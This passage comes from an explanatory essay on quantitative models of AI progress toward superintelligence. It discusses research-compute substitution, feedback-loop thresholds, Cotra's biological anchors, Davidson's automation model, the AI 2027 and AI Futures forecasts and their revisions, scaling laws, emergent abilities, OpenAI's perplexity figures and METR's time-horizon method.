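Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline version were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second version has a more basic weakness, which is that they had no direct figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and the number of large experiments is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

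The ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would. In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

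Forethought argues that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips by running small experiments. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But a method that works in small systems may fail in large ones, and some methods only help at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that software for the main training stage has improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models and 1.5 times a year at small scale. If the best algorithms need ever larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could discover them but be unable to use them.

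Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation of the same finding. Companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large systems because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might look for different algorithms.

The dispute would be easier to settle if models separated the uses of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. It models only the third and leaves the division of compute among the three to future research.

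### A test of whether acceleration has begun

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already be speeding itself up. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

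The equations describe AI development as a loop with three links. Research effort improves software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates if the product of the three elasticities is above 1. The product doesn't depend on the scale chosen for capability, because a change of scale that raises one elasticity lowers the next by the same factor. This avoids the problem of units that made Bostrom's ratio impossible to calculate.

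The first link is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In past data, doubling training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

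They have almost no evidence on the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, which adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback was too weak to reach the threshold over this period, although it appears to be getting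 stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all sources of improvement. Using 10 instead of 3, with research effort still tripling, would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the reported gain of 9%. Research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

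A second way of estimating the missing link agrees with their main result. Cunningham and colleagues show that the link equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a factor that compares the effect of better AI with that of more copies. Based on older data, that factor is about 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. Companies don't publish the share, but it was probably still well below half.

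Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to superintelligence. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, while its judgement and its ability to learn in new settings improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would produce great advances in software and mathematics but much smaller ones elsewhere.

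The loop could also grow stronger through the economy, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. Including this effect requires five more elasticities, and Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating them to future work.

### Other routes from AGI to superintelligence

AI that improves AI is one of four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe in *From AGI to ASI*. The four can happen at the same time, and progress on one may help the others.

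- Scaling means using more compute, larger models and more data. The main uncertainty is how long the economy can supply what this needs.
- Paradigm shifts are new kinds of system or training method, which are nearly impossible to predict.
- Collectives are large groups of AGI systems that work together as companies or markets do. Researchers don't yet know how the ability of such a group grows with its size.
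- Recursive improvement includes better AI designs, the build-up of reusable knowledge and tools, and the gains from specialisation within groups of AI systems.

The law of motion covers only part of the last pathway, so r matters less than much of the debate implies. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running at many times today's speed, would fall short of superintelligence. If r were below 1, software progress would slow down on fixed hardware, but growth in the number and speed of chips could still produce such a workforce.

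They also list seven possible bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | What could go wrong | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Demand for money, chips and energy outgrows supply | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks | The current approach cannot reach AGI | New approaches, perhaps found with AI's help |
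| Harder research | Each advance takes much more effort | AI that forms better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning through interaction, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably judge superhuman work | AI that helps to create and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

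In the simple law of motion, β represents research getting harder, and scarce resources limit research effort. The other five have no term. Evaluation is the most serious omission, because the equation assumes that AI researchers can recognise an improvement when they find one. Chess programs could do this by playing more games, but where no such test exists, developers could select changes that make a system worse.

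Genewein and colleagues don't estimate the size of any bottleneck. They treat it as an open research question whether each one would slow progress slightly or stop it for years.

### Conditions without dates

The equations show which conditions would make AI progress speed up, but they give no dates. They assume AI can already do the research, so they cannot predict when it will be able to. They also measure progress in doublings of software efficiency, and nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. If only three are needed, AI might reach superintelligence within months even if progress were slowing. The limits of software and hardware would matter much more if it took forty.

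Researchers also lack separate values of λ and β for AI research on fixed hardware, a reliable value of σ, and a measure of how much a given gain in capability adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that AI companies devote to running AI, and little on the compute used to train models since 2024. Davidson's 2023 simulation and the AI Futures Project's models therefore rely on estimates or assumptions for such quantities.

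Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict later progress from its early stages. Early acceleration would be hard to detect. With λ at 1 and r at 1.25, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the one before, while Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time of training efficiency for language models from 2012 to 2023 has an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

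## Simulations that link one stage to the next

Modellers have turned to simulations to get dates as well as conditions. They choose a starting point, assign a number or a range to each unknown, and use a computer to calculate when each stage begins. If they use ranges, the computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different values and produces a spread of dates.

### Cotra's biological anchors

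Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report forecasts the arrival of transformative AI by estimating when training it will become affordable. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, so Cotra made six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. The lowest, weighted 5%, is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest, weighted 10%, is the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Three estimates in between, weighted 65% together, are for training a neural network that computes about as fast as the brain, and they differ in how long the network has to work on a task before it learns whether it succeeded. The sixth,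 weighted 10%, is based on the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the chance that none of the six fits.

She then projected that, in round numbers, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the requirement about as often, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of US output. Together, these trends would multiply the effective compute a developer can afford by ten in about two and a half years, or in about four years once spending reaches its ceiling. A requirement a thousand times higher would therefore delay the date by roughly 8 to 12 years. The lowest and highest estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 10^17.

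This model has no stages, so AI can't speed up the three trends along the way. A system with a hundredth of the required compute might be useless or might already do half the work of an AI company, and the forecast would be the same. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from around 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI that automates AI research might be enough to start the later advances, and that is a lower bar than the one she first pictured.

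### Multiplying the odds of each step

Another approach is to list every condition that has to be met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. The paper's target is demanding, since AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and companies must have deployed it at scale.

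| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
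| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The result would be low even in a peaceful and unregulated world, because the probabilities of the first five steps alone multiply to about 1.1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and they discuss two ways this could be misleading.

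Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can give the wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose there are five technical steps, and AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if AGI is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard, so the overall chance for each step is 60%. Multiplying five of these gives 8%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success at the early steps makes it more likely that AGI is easy, and therefore that the later steps will succeed too.

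Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had already happened. For this reason they raised some probabilities, such as that of chip production growing, and lowered others, such as that of avoiding war. Nobody can easily check whether they raised them enough, because doing so means imagining in detail a world where several unlikely things have happened.

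The other danger is that the list covers only one route. AGI that costs far more than $25 an hour could still lower its own cost by improving algorithms and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this but were pessimistic, because they think chips are close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. They also argue that their steps are general enough to cover most routes.

The choice of target affects the answer more than either objection does. Superintelligence, as defined by cognitive work, doesn't need robots, a low hourly cost or huge chip production. Without those three steps, the same table gives about 9%. The calculation also isn't a path model, because it covers what has to happen by 2043 but doesn't predict how long any stage lasts.

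### Davidson's simulation of gradual automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model covers the stages that Cotra left out. It starts when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can do all of them.

In simplified form, the model has three main equations:

effective training compute = computing power × software level

share of tasks AI can do = a rising function of effective training compute

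research effort = (Σ wᵢ · xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In the last equation, xᵢ is the amount of work that people or AI put into task i, and wᵢ is the task's importance. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If ρ is well below zero, the slowest tasks limit overall progress. Research effort improves software and hardware through the law of motion. These improvements raise effective compute, and AI takes over more tasks. Companies also invest more as they see what AI can do.

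Automating more tasks speeds up research most when people have few tasks left. Suppose every research task is essential and AI does half of them using almost no time or resources. People can then put all their time into the other half, and research goes twice as fast. At 80% automation it goes five times as fast, and at 90% ten times.

The length of the takeoff depends mostly on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years, but help from AI shortens it. Davidson gave a 25% probability to a takeoff of less than one year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten, based partly on the model. He thought the next step, from full automation to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year.

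Davidson had only indirect evidence for the factor of 10,000. The same growth would cover the true factor in two years if it were 100, and in six years if it were a million. In principle, researchers could narrow this range by measuring the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of compute as AI improves.

### The two models behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* came with one model for the path up to the automation of coding and another for everything after it.

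AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The forecasters chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it.

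The other method started from the date when AI would do very well on a set of research engineering tests. It then added time for each difference between those tests and real work, such as larger codebases and less feedback. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the document, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other co-authors expected.

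The takeoff model starts with an estimate of how long each later step would take human researchers without AI's help, then divides that time by a progress multiplier. The multiplier is how many times faster AI advances with AI's help than without it. The AI Futures Project estimated that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take about four years without AI's help, and that the multiplier would be 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end.

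The multiplier rises geometrically as the work proceeds. When researchers have completed a fraction f of the step, it equals 5 × 5^f. Adding up the time for each small piece of the work gives:

time = T · (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

Here T is the time without AI, and m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers at the start and end. For this step the result is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about 0.4 years. If both multipliers were half as large, the step would take 0.8 years.

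The table shows the formula's results for the model's central values. A superintelligent AI researcher is an AI that is far better than the best humans at AI research.

| Step | Time without AI | Multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
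| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In this way, 118 years of research fit into about ten months. The arithmetic is correct, but every input is a judgement about systems that did not exist. Nobody can observe how long people would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, because people have never done it. The last step is short only with a multiplier of at least 250, and would take almost four years with a constant multiplier of 25.

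### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. It concentrated on the assumption, made in about 45% of the simulated cases, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth again. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, so it passes whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs before then.

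titotal argued that the forecasters had given too little reason for this shape, which matters far more than the data. The starting point, for example, has very little influence. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and that the first doubling takes five months.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling the same length |
|---|---|---|
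| 15 minutes | 41 months | 81 months |
| 1 second | 47 months | 130 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could only do one-second tasks would be less than six months behind one that could do 15-minute tasks, which are 900 times longer. The forecast therefore depends little on how capable today's AI is.

titotal also ran the assumed curve backwards and found that it missed METR's earlier data. Going back in time, each doubling has to be about 11% longer than the one after it. With a next doubling of five months, the previous ten would have taken about 93 months in total, when at the observed average of seven months they took about 70. But a next doubling of just under four months would match that average, and METR's horizon had in fact been growing faster since 2024. So the past data count against particular settings of the curve more than against its shape. With so few data points,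 straight and accelerating trends can both look reasonable.

The forecasters had already changed some inputs in May 2025 after feedback, which made Eli Lifland's dates somewhat later, and had added an analysis of how much the accelerating curve mattered. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answered the criticisms of the model and its presentation. The forecasters were already restructuring the model and wrote that some of titotal's points had helped them develop the new version.

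### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released that version in December 2025. It simulates both halves of the path together and calculates how much AI contributes at each point instead of using fixed multipliers. The horizon now depends on effective compute, so a slowdown in chip supply also delays the milestones.

The simulation has three stages:

- In the automation of coding, AI takes over a growing share of programming tasks. Coding work and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. The stage ends with the automated coder (AC), AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
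- In the automation of research taste, AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run. The central setting is that the best researchers get about four times as much out of the same experiments as a median researcher does. An SAR has both skills, so a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
- In the intelligence explosion, AI does the research and the law of motion determines whether progress speeds up or fades on the way to TED-AI and superintelligence.

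The simulation leaves out several factors that could change the result, including AI's effect on chip design and production, which could make a takeoff faster. It also treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, although good data may be harder to get. Each forecaster therefore adjusts the output by hand to reach a personal forecast. Brendan Halstead, for instance, caps the time from AC to TED-AI at ten, five or two years in many of his runs to allow for faster chip production. In a quarter of them he also sets a minimum of six months in case some necessary step can't be rushed.

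### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The table separates the scenario, the model's output and the forecasters' own views, which press reports often mix up. Lifland's 2025 figures are for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than AC.

| Date | Model output | Personal forecasts | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Superhuman coder: December 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 (Lifland) | Starting point |
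| December 2025 | AC: May 2031. ASI: July 2034 | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | New model, with less help from AI before AC |
| April 2026 | – | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement for AC (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AC: 70% by January 2030 (Halstead's settings) | AC: 60% by January 2030 (Halstead). SAR: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) | New ways to predict AC, and time to retrain models |
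| November 2026 | SAR: February 2027, after filtering | SAR: likely in 2027 (all authors). TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 (all authors) | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* put the December 2025 delay in the forecast at about three years, and Isshiki (2026), in the Japanese trade press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, put it at about four. The delay for coding was about two and a half years when measured from one model's output to the next model's. The scenario had never been the forecasters' median, and Lifland had always expected superhuman coders in 2030.

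The developers attribute most of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Isshiki instead emphasises the new model's limits on power, data centres and chips. Both changes come more from better modelling than from new measurements of AI.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the dates earlier, mainly because METR had published a new version of its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

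A rough calculation separates the two effects. His old median was about 46 months after January 2026. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months reduces this to about 33 months. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months, which leaves 27 months, close to his new median of mid-2028. So about two thirds of the change came from a faster measured trend and one third from his new opinion about the requirement.

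**August 2026.** In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates but revised their method. They had decided that time horizons were a weak basis for predicting AC, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to AC or whether any finite one would be enough. They added a method based on company revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They trusted the coding uplift method most.

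The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

The present uplift is much less certain than this suggests. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, and the survey data imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months when corrected for one unusually strong model. AC arrives in May 2027 with these values. It arrives in the spring of 2030 with Kokotajlo's own doubling time and an uplift of 1.04, the lowest he thought plausible.

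Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck by the close agreement between the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue, and that this made him slightly more confident. The methods use different data, but he chose the inputs for all of them, including the level of each measure that would count as AC. The update mentions the risk of unconscious bias towards existing views. Its authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his.

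The August version also added the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters clarified that their dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been forecasting on that basis, but the written explanation had implied that the dates allowed for government action and other slowdowns. Any differences between older and newer forecasts may therefore arise partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

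**November 2026.** The largest change came less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by about 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, a multiplier of at least 1.7 in November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

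They then predicted the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending reported gains in staff productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
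| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but that these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their individual probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

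### Whether the data constrain the forecasts

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new data, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later and identified the inputs that caused the changes. It had also published a probability distribution beforehand, so outsiders can tell how surprising the November estimate was, and a single event with a 4% probability doesn't refute a model.

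The size of the reaction is harder to defend. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his own median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest cause was a report in which METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Other researchers also cannot fully check the report, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

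Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He questions whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact position of a few points on a graph. But he also thinks they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration. On that view, the forecasters were slow to use this evidence and caught up all at once because of the new report.

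Discarding the runs whose multiplier is too low doesn't repair the old model. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs would be left. Those runs probably combine several unusual values, and the forecast depends on which combinations remain. When Lifland and colleagues also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find the cause, nobody knows whether the same error affects the later stages.

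The simple extrapolations are less exposed to this problem, and they all give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But they aren't independent, because several of them use Anthropic's figures or its employees' reports. Data from elsewhere suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict. These figures don't contradict METR's findings about Anthropic, since the tasks differ and the companies may too. But a modeller who started from OpenAI's records would get a later date.

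Time horizons and coding uplift change every few months, so an error about AC shows up quickly, as it did in April. No comparable data exist for the path after SAR. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long delay between SAR and TED-AI usually think AI will need data from other fields, which take time to collect. METR's findings are not evidence for or against that argument, yet the forecast for TED-AI moved earlier along with the one for SAR.

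That happened because the model assumes the link between the two milestones. The revisions up to AC do look like learning, although each date still depends partly on the forecasters' opinions about what counts as reaching AC. For the stages from SAR to superintelligence, only the model's structure and its estimates of inputs such as research taste have changed, and no observed transition has tested these changes.

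The November forecast for SAR will be easier to judge. If development continues without a deliberate slowdown and no company has such a system by January 2028, something all the forecasters considered likely will not have happened. The forecasters are also calling for an industry-wide pause, which would leave the forecast untested.

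## What trends in test scores can and cannot predict

Simulations of the path to superintelligence need a starting point and a rate of change, and modellers usually take both from trends in test scores. A language model's error in predicting text follows the most regular of these trends, but it is the least useful for judging what the model can do.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers test it on held-out text, which it didn't see in training. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

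In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the curve a widely used form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

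L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b by training many smaller models.

With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in the fitted values, but developers still use equations of this form.

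The equation does not show what the larger model will be able to do. A valuable new skill can make almost no difference to the loss. For example, if one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and mastering it raises the probability a model gives those tokens from 10% to 90%, the model's loss falls by only 0.0002.

Loss is also hard to project by date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* plots the results of 231 models and notes that it is unclear how much of the improvement came from larger scale and how much from better algorithms. A forecast that extends the combined trend assumes that both will continue at their past pace.

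### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of skills that seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved steeply.

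Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the sudden jumps in test scores. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model improves steadily, but its score jumps if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. In the large collection of tests they examined, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods.

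This helps researchers who can see the partial scores in advance. The jump still matters, because four correct digits are no use to someone who needs the whole number. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. In their study, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

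Meta used smaller models to predict how well a large Llama 3 model would score on a test of school science. It first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert this into a score. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low. But Meta fitted the curve partly to earlier models that could already answer many of the questions, so the method is much less useful for a task that every existing model fails.

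Later results have been less encouraging. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A forecaster using such trends would have to know beforehand which tasks scale predictably.

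### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so these numbers aren't comparable with the losses above.

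In the table, the average probability is e^(−log-perplexity), a geometric mean. It assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
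| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (future models) | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at these values. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, so nobody can properly score his forecast.

Perplexity is also only loosely related to ability. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity, although they were released nearly three years apart. Over that period, the length of software task that OpenAI's best model could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Most of that gain came from training after the main run, including training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges does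 not lower perplexity.

The opposite can happen too. GPT-4.5 had a much larger main training run than earlier models, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Perplexity has improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. According to Zvi, the forecaster Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Also, as models approach the unknown floor, E, each gain in perplexity gets smaller even if the matching gain in ability gets larger, so a slowdown in perplexity gains could hide an acceleration in what AI can do.

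Results from different companies can be compared only in special cases. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and divides text into tokens the same way. Most developers don't have that access and divide text differently.

### How METR measures a time horizon

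METR avoids the gap between loss and ability by testing models on tasks. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which works as follows:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR records how long they take. The 170 tasks in the original study ranged from choices that take a second to projects that take about eight hours.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results.
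3. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve in the third step can be written as:

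chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks. The four-hour figure is close to the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon Naam gives as four hours. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 16 hours, which the model may finish in much less time.

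The approach assumes that tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, and METR found that they do. Models from early 2025 completed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

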